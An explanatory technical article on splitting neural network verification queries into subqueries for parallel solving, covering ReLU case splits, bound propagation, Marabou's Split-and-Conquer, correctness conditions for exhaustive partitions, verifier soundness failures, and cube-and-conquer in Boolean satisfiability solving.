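# Splitting a neural network verification query into subqueries for parallel solving

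## What a verification query asks and why it is hard to answer

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this because it checks only some of the inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that engineers had run an aircraft collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and even that could not rule out a faulty response between the samples. A verification query is the yes-or-no question of whether any input in the region leads the network to a forbidden output, and a verifier must search the whole region to answer it. A single query on a network of a few hundred neurons can take hours, so researchers split queries into smaller ones and solve them in parallel on many processors.

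### Networks, phases and queries

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as a weight matrix $A$, a bias vector $b$ and an activation function $f$, which map an input vector $x$ to $f(Ax+b)$. Without activation functions, the layers would combine into one affine map, and ordinary linear programming could answer any query about it. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a widely used activation function, computes $\max(0,z)$.

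A ReLU has two phases. In the active phase, its input $z$ is positive and passes through unchanged. In the inactive phase, $z$ is negative and the output is zero. Both phases give the same output at $z = 0$. Each phase is linear, so the query is hard only because the phase of each neuron is unknown.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this plays out. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$, two ReLU neurons and one output:

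$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

The input region is a box, defined by a lower and an upper bound for each input. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ always stays below 3.5. The query is then whether $y$ can reach 3.5.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, define a query as a conjunction, that is, a list of constraints that must all hold together, each of them either linear or a ReLU constraint. Every neuron contributes two variables, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for the value that leaves. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the sums, the example becomes:

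$$-1\le x_1\le 1,\quad -1\le x_2\le 1,\quad z_1=x_1+x_2,\quad z_2=x_1-x_2,$$
$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2,\quad y\ge 3.5.$$

The last constraint is the negation of the property. If some values satisfy all the constraints, the answer is SAT, and the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a counterexample. Otherwise, the answer is UNSAT and the property holds everywhere in the box. UNSAT is usually the answer people want, even though it sounds negative. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field's annual competition follows the same convention, with specifications that describe counterexamples.

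Sometimes the negated property is a disjunction. For example, if the property is that a digit classifier labels every image near a given one as a 7, the negation is that at least one of the other nine labels scores at least as high as 7 on some nearby image. Wu and colleagues check each of the nine labels in a separate query, and the property holds if all nine queries are UNSAT.

A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. The competition rules therefore place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation when two tools disagree. However, many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks run in floating-point arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass in one implementation and fail in another. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input constraints. According to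 Ladner and colleagues, a tool still earns points for a counterexample whose output misses the specification by at most $10^{-4}$, but that counterexample does not count against a tool that answered UNSAT. An UNSAT answer is a claim about the entire region, so testing a single input cannot confirm it.

### What bounds can and cannot settle

Bound propagation takes the least computation of any approach to a query. It computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the ranges of the inputs. The upper bound of a weighted sum is calculated from the upper bound of each value with a positive weight and the lower bound of each value with a negative weight. The lower bound uses the opposite choices. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

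In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie in $[-2,2]$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie in $[0,2]$, and $y$ lies in $[0,4]$. Since 3.5 falls inside that range, these bounds do not settle the query.

The true maximum of $y$ is only 2. The neuron $h_1$ reaches 2 at the corner $(1,1)$, where $h_2$ is zero, and $h_2$ reaches 2 at $(1,-1)$, where $h_1$ is zero. Interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, so it adds their maxima even though no input attains both.

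Tighter methods keep part of the connection. Marabou, an open-source verifier that began as a re-implementation of Reluplex, has seven such analyses in its second version. Its default is DeepPoly/CROWN, which bounds neurons by linear functions rather than constants (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). On the range $[-2,2]$, the graph of a ReLU lies on or below the line $(z+2)/2$. Adding the two lines for $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $y\le x_1+2$, hence $y\le 3$, which closes the query. The example therefore stays open only for a solver restricted to interval bounds. That restriction keeps the arithmetic short, but tighter bounds can also leave queries open on larger networks.

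Bounds that do not decide the query can still fix a ReLU. If the range of $z$ lies entirely above zero, the neuron is active on the whole region, and if it lies entirely below zero, the neuron is inactive. In either case, a linear equation replaces the ReLU constraint. In the example, both ranges straddle zero, so neither neuron is fixed.

A verifier that relied on bounds alone would have to answer "unknown" here. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls a solver sound if the property holds whenever the solver reports that it does. A complete solver never returns "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. A sound and complete solver that always terminates answers every query correctly, given enough time.

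### Why the time can be so long

The time may be enormous. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a SAT answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time in the worst case. They encoded 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about Boolean formulas, as a network. A clause with three literals $q_1,q_2,q_3$, each 0 or 1, becomes

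$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. Add up the clauses, require the total to equal their number, and the query is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. Some further gadgets keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1.

Katz and colleagues' claim was right, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that its numbers can be written in polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of phases, one for each ReLU. Once the phases are known, every constraint is linear, and a linear program can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is therefore tractable for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, and the choice of phases makes it hard in general. A network with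 $n$ ReLUs has $2^n$ conceivable lists, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Simplifying the architecture does not help much, since the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Having few inputs does not guarantee that a network is easy to verify. A network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer divides its input space into at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions on which it is linear. A program can enumerate these regions and solve a linear problem on each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that this brute-force method is essentially optimal in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the hardness of 3-SAT. Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case.

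### How a Reluplex-style solver works

Reluplex builds on simplex, the standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, and puts off the ReLU constraints for as long as possible. At first it treats the $z$ and the $h$ of a neuron as if they were unrelated. Simplex looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints and bounds. If there are none, the query is UNSAT. If the values it finds also satisfy the ReLU constraints, the query is SAT. Otherwise the solver picks a violated ReLU and repairs it, either by changing $z$ to match $h$ or by changing $h$ to match $z$. If the repair pushes another variable out of its bounds, simplex then corrects that variable.

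Repair alone is sometimes enough to answer a query. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with one input $v$ between 0 and 1, two ReLUs that receive $v$ and $-v$, and an output equal to the sum of the ReLUs' outputs. The query is whether the network's output can lie between 0.5 and 1. The solver raises this output to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output up to 0.5 while its input is still 0. It repairs this mismatch by raising the neuron's input to 0.5. Two simplex corrections then move $v$ to 0.5 and the second neuron's input to $-0.5$, and all the constraints hold.

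On the query about 3.5, repairs keep undoing one another. Simplex may propose $h_1=2$ and $h_2=1.5$ with both inputs at 0. Raising $z_1$ to 2 requires setting both inputs to 1, but then $z_2$ is 0 when it must be 1.5 to match $h_2$. Raising $z_2$ to 1.5 limits $z_1$ to at most 0.5. No series of repairs can succeed because the query is UNSAT.

At this point the solver makes a case split on one troublesome ReLU, adding $z\le 0$ and $h=0$ in one case and $z\ge 0$ and $h=z$ in the other. Each case has one fewer ReLU constraint and a tighter bound, which bound propagation may use to fix the phases of other neurons. If one case leads to a contradiction, the solver backtracks and tries the other.

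The number of repairs allowed before a split is a tuning choice. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU after repairing it five times. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 20 in their 2020 experiments and lowered it to 1 for networks with at most ten inputs. Combining splitting with bound propagation matters more than the threshold. Splitting eagerly on every ReLU would produce up to $2^n$ linear problems, but Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined all the rest.

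The Reluplex paper's comparison with general-purpose software suggests that case splitting is the slow part. On eight simple satisfiable queries with a four-hour limit, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Judging by its logs, it was fast whenever it needed no case split and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Eight queries on two networks is a small sample, and the solvers have changed since. Marabou now runs a different procedure between splits, DeepSoI, which minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints, but it keeps the outer loop of case splits and bound propagation.

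### The test networks

Much of the evidence on dividing queries comes from two quite different kinds of network. One is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with networks that need less than 3 MB. They trained one network for each pairing of one of five previous advisories with one of nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

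Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, and the first four became a standard benchmark. Each mean time below is their total time divided by the number of networks solved.

| Property | Situation | What must hold for the "clear of conflict" score | Result | Mean time per solved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | At most 1500 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | about 9,600 s |
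| 2 | Same as property 1 | Not the highest of the five | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | about 2,300 s |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not the lowest of the five | 42 UNSAT | about 670 s |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Not the lowest of the five | 42 UNSAT | about 300 s |

The negation of each property is a conjunction, so each pairing of a network with a property is one query. Difficulty varies widely even though the networks all have the same architecture. Property 1 took about 32 times as long per network as property 4. The many violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Wu and colleagues later ran all four properties on all 45 networks, for a total of 180 queries.

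The other kind of network takes images as input. TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small greyscale camera picture. Wu and colleagues used two versions, one with 2,048 inputs and 128 ReLUs and one with 128 inputs and 176 ReLUs. The query is whether changing each pixel by at most $\delta$ can increase the estimated distance from the centreline by at least $\epsilon$ metres, with $\delta$ as small as a single grey level. They also used three MNIST classifiers of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and between 100 and 400 ReLUs. For these, the query is whether a small perturbation can make the network classify a given image as one particular wrong digit, rather than as any of the nine wrong digits.

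ACAS Xu has 60 ReLUs per input, while the larger TinyTaxiNet has 16 inputs per ReLU. This difference affects where it makes sense to split a query. All these networks are small by today's standards, but ACAS Xu remained among the 2026 competition benchmarks, alongside image networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

### From case splits to separate processors

A sequential solver works through its case splits one after the other. On property 1, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per solved network. Each case is the original query with an added constraint, so a solver can work on it without waiting for the result of its sibling. Two processors can take the two cases of one split, and four can take the cases of two rounds of splits. Marabou's parallel mode, Split-and-Conquer, relies on this independence.

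Solving subqueries in separate processes can prevent one process from using what another finds. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction eight splits deep, it may trace the contradiction to the fifth split and undo the later three at once. A process that holds only one piece of the query cannot share such a finding with the others unless the system provides a way to communicate it. Adding processors is also not enough by itself, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of splits. A thousand processors cover about ten levels of two-way splits, whereas the deepest chains of nested splits on property 1 averaged 47. Beyond ten levels, the gain depends on whether splitting produces subqueries that are easier to solve than the original query.

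## When a division into subqueries gives the right answer

Splitting a query is useful only if the answers to the subqueries combine into the right answer to the original query. This depends on how the division covers the query and on the base solver, the verifier that runs on each subquery.

### Exhaustive partitions

Let $\varphi$ be a query and $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$ its subqueries. Wu and colleagues call the partition exhaustive if

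$$\varphi\;\equiv\;\varphi_1\lor\varphi_2\lor\dots\lor\varphi_n.$$

A division gives the right answer if an assignment of values solves the query $\varphi$ exactly when it solves at least one subquery. Each subquery usually has the form $\varphi\land p_i$, where $p_i$ is an added constraint such as a tighter input bound or a fixed phase. Anything that solves $\varphi\land p_i$ also solves $\varphi$, so it remains only to check coverage, meaning that every solution of $\varphi$ satisfies at least one $p_i$.

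In the earlier example, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and the query is whether $y$ can reach 3.5. Interval bounds on the whole box gave $y\le 4$, which did not settle the query. If we split the box at $x_2=0$, then on the half with $x_2\ge 0$ the first neuron outputs at most 2 and the second at most 1, so $y\le 3$. On the other half the two neurons' bounds are swapped, so again $y\le 3$. Both subqueries are UNSAT and the halves cover the box, so the original query is UNSAT.

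A correct answer requires slightly less than equivalence. In *Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving*, Wilson, Noetzli and colleagues (2023) require only that the disjunction be satisfiable exactly when the original formula is. Their paper concerns satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends Boolean satisfiability with theories such as arithmetic. In the example, flipping the sign of $x_2$ leaves $y$ unchanged, so a solver could check only the half with $x_2\ge0$. This would lose some solutions, but if any exist, at least one would remain in the half being checked. Such shortcuts must be proved correct for each network, whereas an exhaustive partition is correct for any network.

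### The correctness argument

Marabou's Split-and-Conquer algorithm gives each subquery a time limit and further divides any subquery that exceeds it. Wu and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the algorithm is sound and complete if the base solver is sound and complete and every division is exhaustive. They omit the proof, which is short, because the result is well known.

If the algorithm returns SAT, the base solver found a solution to some subquery. That subquery is the original query with constraints added, so the same solution also solves the original query.

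Suppose instead that the parallel solver returns UNSAT. The first division is exhaustive, so every solution of the original query initially solves at least one unfinished subquery. This remains true throughout the run. When a worker proves a subquery UNSAT, dropping it loses no solutions. When a subquery runs out of time, the solver divides it into parts that together cover all of its solutions. Once no unfinished subqueries remain, the original query cannot have a solution.

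The argument shows that any answer the algorithm returns is correct, but not that it always returns one. Wu and colleagues remark separately that the algorithm terminates under modest assumptions about the solver and the partition, provided that the time limit grows with each division.

### What fails when a premise is missing

**An unsound base solver** may report UNSAT on a subquery that has a solution. The overall answer is then wrong unless the solver reports SAT on another subquery. If all the solutions lie in one subquery, a single such error makes the overall answer wrong.

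Such mistakes happen in practice. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks containing 206 planted counterexamples that strong search attacks fail to find. For one network that uses average pooling, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported all nine instances with planted counterexamples as verified when they split on neuron phases. When they split on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN was still wrong on six and NeuralSAT on three. The errors came from a bug in a bound-propagation library that both tools used, which assumed that the step between pooling windows always equals their width. The developers have since fixed the bug, and the 2025 verification competition included a version of the benchmark in which every instance is SAT, so an UNSAT report likely indicates a bug.

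Floating-point arithmetic weakens the premise in another way. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that exposed wrong results from a complete verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that bounds correct in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because the order of additions affects the result. In double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. The paper also presents networks whose behaviour depends on such details, and all the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Dividing the query does not help, since each subquery is about the same idealised network.

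**An incomplete base solver** may return "unknown" on some subqueries or report violations that are not real. A false SAT on any subquery makes the overall answer SAT, but running the network on the reported input shows the error. An "unknown" may be resolved by dividing the subquery further. Branch-and-bound verifiers do this to get definite answers from bounding methods that are incomplete on their own, as in the split at $x_2=0$ with interval bounds.

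**A partition with a gap** can produce a wrong UNSAT answer, but SAT answers remain correct. Suppose the example is restricted to $x_1\ge0$ and the query is whether $y$ can be 0 or less. The only solution is the origin, because $y$ is at least $2x_1$ and equals $|x_2|$ when $x_1=0$. If one subquery requires $x_2<0$ and the other requires $x_2>0$, both exclude the origin and are UNSAT, so the combined answer is wrong even with a perfect base solver.

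The algorithm may never **terminate**. Suppose the query is whether $y$ can reach 2, which happens only on the edge $x_1=1$. Suppose also that the base solver computes interval bounds and tests the centre of each box, and that the algorithm halves every undecided box. The bounds can never exclude a box that touches this edge, and testing its centre never finds a solution because the centre lies off the edge, where $y<2$. In exact arithmetic, the halving therefore never ends. Even with a complete base solver, the algorithm can run forever if every subquery gets five seconds and every division leaves a subquery that needs ten. Time limits that keep growing prevent this if some finite limit is enough for every subquery.

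### One SAT is enough, but UNSAT needs every subquery

If any subquery is SAT, the original query is SAT and all the other workers can stop. The original query is UNSAT only if every subquery is UNSAT. If no subquery is SAT and at least one is unresolved, the answer to the original query is unknown.

The asymmetry also affects the waiting time. With one worker per subquery and solving times $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the time to an answer is

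$$T_{\mathrm{SAT}}=\min_{i:\,\varphi_i\text{ is SAT}}t_i,\qquad T_{\mathrm{UNSAT}}=\max_i t_i.$$

Suppose four workers solve four subqueries in parallel, and the subqueries take 5, 20, 40 and 600 seconds. If the 20-second subquery is the only satisfiable one, the run ends after 20 seconds. If all four are unsatisfiable, the run takes 600 seconds, and three workers are idle for most of that time unless the algorithm divides the slow subquery again.

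An overall time limit can therefore leave a query unanswered even after many of its subqueries have been solved. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, ran 491 queries with repeated input splitting and a limit of 1,200 seconds each. Their baseline method ran out of time on two. Such a run still gives useful information, because the property holds throughout each box proved UNSAT. If the split is on phases, the proved part consists of the inputs that put certain neurons in certain phases, which is harder to describe to a user.

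Checking an UNSAT answer also takes a lot of work, since its proof needs an argument for every leaf of the tree of case splits. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) checked Marabou's proofs for 113 UNSAT queries. Only 77 leaves failed the check, but they left 16 of the proofs incomplete. The UNSAT answers themselves were correct.

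In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) used a theorem prover to confirm that the two phases of a ReLU cover every solution. Their checker also tests, at each split in a proof, that the two branches are the two phases of one ReLU. It is much slower than Marabou's own checker, averaging about 106 seconds per proof against 0.05 seconds. Neither checker could certify a parallel run at the time, because Marabou 2.0 could not yet produce proofs in its parallel mode (Wu and colleagues, 2024).

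### Boundaries, rounding and disjunctions

Subqueries may overlap. If two boxes share the face $x_2=0$, a solution on that face belongs to both, and either worker may find it. Wilson and colleagues point out that disjoint subproblems are desirable only because they avoid duplicate work. The two phases of a ReLU can also overlap where its input is exactly zero.

Wu and colleagues avoid the overlap in their example by dividing $-2\le x_1\le1$ into $-2\le x_1<-0.5$ and $-0.5\le x_1\le1$. However, their definition of a query allows only $\le$, $\ge$ and $=$. Changing the $<$ to $\le$ is safe, and the two subqueries then share the face $x_1=-0.5$. Using $x_1\le-0.5-\epsilon$ instead, for a small positive $\epsilon$, would leave a gap just below $-0.5$.

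Rounding a split point is harmless if both subqueries use the same rounded number, because the boxes still meet, just at a slightly different point. Rounding it separately for each box can leave a gap. If a program splits at $1/3$ and writes the left box's upper bound as 0.3333 and the right box's lower bound as 0.3334, no subquery covers the inputs in between. Rounding each box outwards makes the boxes overlap slightly, which adds almost no work.

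A forbidden output set that is a disjunction already divides the query before anyone splits a box or a phase. The robustness query for a digit classifier, with its nine wrong labels, has this form:

$$\varphi\;\equiv\;\bigvee_{i\ne c}\bigl(\varphi_{\mathrm{net}}\land s_i\ge s_c\bigr),$$

where $\varphi_{\mathrm{net}}$ describes the network and the input region, $s_i$ is the score of label $i$ and $c$ is the correct label. The nine subqueries can overlap, because two wrong labels may both beat the correct one on the same image. Dividing each into four boxes gives 36 subqueries, and robustness requires all 36 to be UNSAT. An UNSAT answer for one targeted label, the kind of query that Wu and colleagues used on MNIST, proves only that the perturbation cannot produce that label. Joining the nine conditions with "and" would be a worse mistake, since the query would then look for an image on which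 all nine wrong labels win at once.

A subquery can also be as hard as its parent. If we divide the running example at $x_1=0$ instead of $x_2=0$, interval bounds give $y\le2$ on the half with $x_1\le0$, which closes that subquery. On the other half they give $y\le4$, the same as before the split. The partition is still exhaustive and any answer is still correct, but the second subquery is no easier than the original by this measure. Wu and colleagues report that for many possible splits, one or both subqueries take about as long as the original or longer. In principle, a subquery should never need a longer proof than its parent, because any proof that the parent has no solutions also applies to the subquery. The extra time probably comes from the solver's heuristics, which may lead to worse choices after a small change to the constraints.

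### What independence means

Workers can solve subqueries without exchanging information about the search. Each worker receives a subquery and reports SAT, UNSAT or a timeout, then receives another subquery or an instruction to stop. Wilson and colleagues note that this scheme needs no synchronisation during solving.

Independent subqueries can share information but need not. Elsaleh and colleagues let each subquery inherit its parent's conflicts, which are combinations of phases the solver has shown to be impossible. This is sound because the child's box lies inside the parent's, so anything impossible for the parent is impossible for the child. On their 491 queries, inheriting conflicts cut the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

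Passing conflicts between siblings is not safe in general. Suppose the query is whether $y$ can reach 1.5, with the box divided at $x_1=0$. When both neurons are active, $y=2x_1$, so a solver working on $x_1\le0$ derives the conflict that they cannot both be active. If the worker on $x_1\ge0$ used this conflict, it would exclude the input $(1,0)$, where both neurons are active and $y=2$. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner, 2026) describes a parallel version of the SMT solver z3 in which workers share newly learned facts only when those facts hold for the entire formula.

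### Division, portfolios and batches

Portfolios and batches are two other common ways to use many processors. In a portfolio, every worker attempts the whole query with a different solver, setting or random seed, and the first to finish supplies the answer. Marabou 2.0 offers this mode as well as Split-and-Conquer, because its default search procedure involves random choices. In a batch, each worker works on a separate query, such as one of the 180 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property.

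| | Dividing one query | Portfolio | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker solves | A different subquery | The whole query | A different query |
| One SAT result | Settles the query | Settles the query | Settles that query only |
| One UNSAT result | Closes one subquery | Settles the query | Settles that query only |
| One worker times out | UNSAT impossible until that subquery is solved | No harm if another worker finishes | That query stays open |

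A portfolio can be no faster than its fastest member running alone, so extra processors bring diminishing returns. Division does not have this limit, but it depends on finding splits that make the subqueries easier. The two can also be combined. When Shapiro and colleagues' system has no unassigned subproblems left, it assigns several workers with different random seeds to the same subproblem. Running queries as a batch increases the number answered per hour, but the slowest query still takes as long as it would on a single processor.

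## Cube-and-conquer in Boolean satisfiability solving

Cube-and-conquer is one method that Boolean satisfiability researchers developed for splitting a problem into easier pieces. One solver puts a lot of work into choosing the split, and a different kind of solver then handles the pieces. Heule, Kullmann and colleagues introduced the method in *Cube and Conquer* (2011), and Wu and colleagues name it as the inspiration for Split-and-Conquer.

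### How the method works

Each formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause is a disjunction of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Unit propagation applies this rule until nothing more follows, much as bound propagation fixes ReLUs in a network. A cube is a conjunction of literals, such as $a\land\lnot b$, and adding it to the formula creates one subproblem.

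In the first phase, a lookahead solver builds a tree of decisions. At each node it does the following:

1. It sets a candidate variable to true, runs unit propagation and measures how far the formula shrinks. It then undoes the change and tries false.
2. If one of the two values leads to a contradiction, it fixes the variable to the other value for the rest of that branch.
3. After trying the candidates, it branches on the variable with the largest product of the two measurements.
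4. When a cutoff rule applies, it stops and records the decisions on the path as a cube.

Multiplying the two measurements favours variables that simplify the formula whichever value they take. For example, measurements of 5 and 5 give 25, whereas 1 and 9 give 9. The measurement can be the number of variables that receive a value, or a weighted count of the clauses that become shorter but are not yet satisfied. Heule and colleagues found that the first works better on industrial formulas and the second on formulas with few two-literal clauses.

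Here is a formula with five variables:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor c)\land(b\lor c\lor\lnot d)\land(\lnot b\lor\lnot c\lor d)\\
{}\land{}&(a\lor c\lor d)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot c\lor\lnot d)\land(\lnot a\lor b\lor d)\land(a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot d)\\
{}\land{}&(a\lor b\lor e)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot e).
\end{aligned}$$

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) use the first eight clauses as an example in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Setting $a$ to true shortens four clauses, and so does setting it to false, which gives a score of $4\times4=16$. The score of $b$ is also 16, while $c$ and $d$ score 9 and $e$ scores 1. Splitting on $a$ and $b$ produces four cubes:

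| Cube | Unit propagation forces | Clause that then fails |
|---|---|---|
| $a\land b$ | $c$, then $d$ | $\lnot a\lor\lnot c\lor\lnot d$ |
| $a\land\lnot b$ | $d$, then $c$ | $\lnot a\lor\lnot c\lor\lnot d$ |
| $\lnot a\land b$ | $\lnot d$, then $\lnot c$ | $a\lor c\lor d$ |
| $\lnot a\land\lnot b$ | $\lnot c$, then $\lnot d$ | $a\lor c\lor d$ |

All four cubes lead to contradictions, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the clause $a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot d$, the cube $\lnot a\land b$ would have a solution with $d$ true, and the formula would be satisfiable. On such a small formula, a real lookahead solver would find these contradictions while testing $b$, before it recorded any cubes. On hard formulas, solving the cubes still requires further search.

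The second phase searches each cube using conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver assumes one cube and looks for a solution. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Some learned clauses also apply to other cubes. Suppose the solver refutes $x_5\land x_7\land x_8\land x_2$ but needs only $x_8$ and $x_2$ to do so. It can then add $\lnot x_8\lor\lnot x_2$, which refutes every other cube that contains both literals. This is safe because the new clause contains the negations of the assumptions it depends on, so it holds for the entire formula.

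### Why two kinds of solver

A lookahead solver runs many trial propagations before each decision. This extra computation is worthwhile near the top of the search tree, where one decision affects everything below it. A CDCL solver decides quickly, usually on variables from recent conflicts. It does well when a short refutation exists but, according to Heule, Kullmann and Marek, performs poorly otherwise. They also say that lookahead makes poor decisions once a short refutation is available. Cube-and-conquer therefore uses lookahead to split the problem until short refutations appear, then switches to CDCL.

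Kullmann noticed the effect while computing van der Waerden numbers. The number for the pair $(k_1,k_2)$ is the smallest $n$ such that, however one divides the integers from 1 to $n$ into two sets, the first contains $k_1$ evenly spaced numbers or the second contains $k_2$. The palindromic version considers only divisions that read the same in both directions. Heule and colleagues compared cube-and-conquer with the best single solver they had for each problem:

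| Problem | Best single solver | Cube-and-conquer | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,15)$, $n=218$ | 20 hours | 4 hours | 32,331 |
| $(4,8)$, $n=146$ | 8 hours | 4 hours | 65,270 |
| $(5,6)$, $n=206$ | stopped after a week | about a day | 91,001 |
| Palindromic $(5,8)$, $n=323$ | 53 days | 40 hours | 87,667 |

All these runs used a single core, so the savings came from dividing the problem, not from parallel hardware. The $(3,15)$ problem would also parallelise well, since no cube took longer than five seconds.

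The second test used 15 industrial formulas that no solver had solved during the 2009 SAT competition. Within four hours, cube-and-conquer solved eight on 12 cores. The portfolio solver Plingeling solved six, also on 12 cores, and ManySAT, a portfolio on four cores, solved four. PT-Learn, which divides formulas repeatedly on a grid of computers, solved 12, but it ran up to 60 jobs at once. Although cube-and-conquer solved more formulas than either portfolio, it ran out of time on two very large hardware-verification formulas that both portfolios solved.

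### Where to stop splitting

The cutoff determines the number of cubes. If the lookahead solver stops splitting too early, some cubes are still hard, and other workers sit idle while one works on a hard cube. If it stops too late, the conquer phase has a huge number of easy cubes to solve, and the lookahead takes more time than it saves. Ideally, the cubes take similar times to solve, and their total solving time is no more than that of the undivided formula.

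Stopping after a fixed number of decisions is simple but works badly, because the two values of a variable often have very different consequences. On the van der Waerden problems it was much better to stop once a given number of variables had values. Industrial formulas are less uniform. In some of them a single decision gives values to 10% of the variables, while in others this takes more than 100 decisions. Heule and colleagues therefore multiply the two counts and stop when

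$$|D|\cdot|D\cup I|>\theta\cdot|V|,$$

where $D$ is the set of decisions, $I$ the set of assignments that follow from them and $V$ the set of variables. The threshold $\theta$ starts at 1,000 and rises by 5% at every node. It drops by 30% when the lookahead solver itself finds a contradiction, because a CDCL solver would probably have found it sooner, and also when a branch has more than 20 decisions.

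This rule still gave very uneven results. On one formula about multiplier circuits, 86,583 cubes took 3,218 seconds of total computing time and 269 seconds of wall-clock time, so 12 threads were about 12 times as fast as one on the same cubes. On another formula, 19,773 cubes took 5,927 seconds of total computing time and 5,561 seconds of wall-clock time, because a single cube took up most of the computing time and left 11 threads almost idle. A run on one core finished this formula in 2,632 seconds, less than half the time of the 12-core run.

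Van der Tak, Heule and Biere report in *Concurrent Cube-and-Conquer* (2014) that they often saw the same pattern, in which a solver may finish thousands or millions of cubes almost instantly and then spend most of its time on one or two. The cutoff rule has to predict how a CDCL solver will perform before that solver starts.

Their concurrent variant avoids the guess by running both solvers on the same branch. The lookahead solver sends each decision literal to the CDCL solver, which adds it as an assumption. Both solvers move on to the next branch as soon as either refutes the current one, so a branch ends when it has actually become easy for one of them.

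Without a cutoff, however, there is no list of cubes to hand out to other workers, and two processors always work on the same branch. Van der Tak and colleagues therefore restore a cutoff and adjust its threshold according to which solver refutes a cube first. Each cube has a score that rises with the number of decisions and assigned variables. If the CDCL solver is first, the threshold moves towards 0.4 times the cube's score, so later branches stop earlier. If the lookahead solver is first, the threshold moves towards three times the score.

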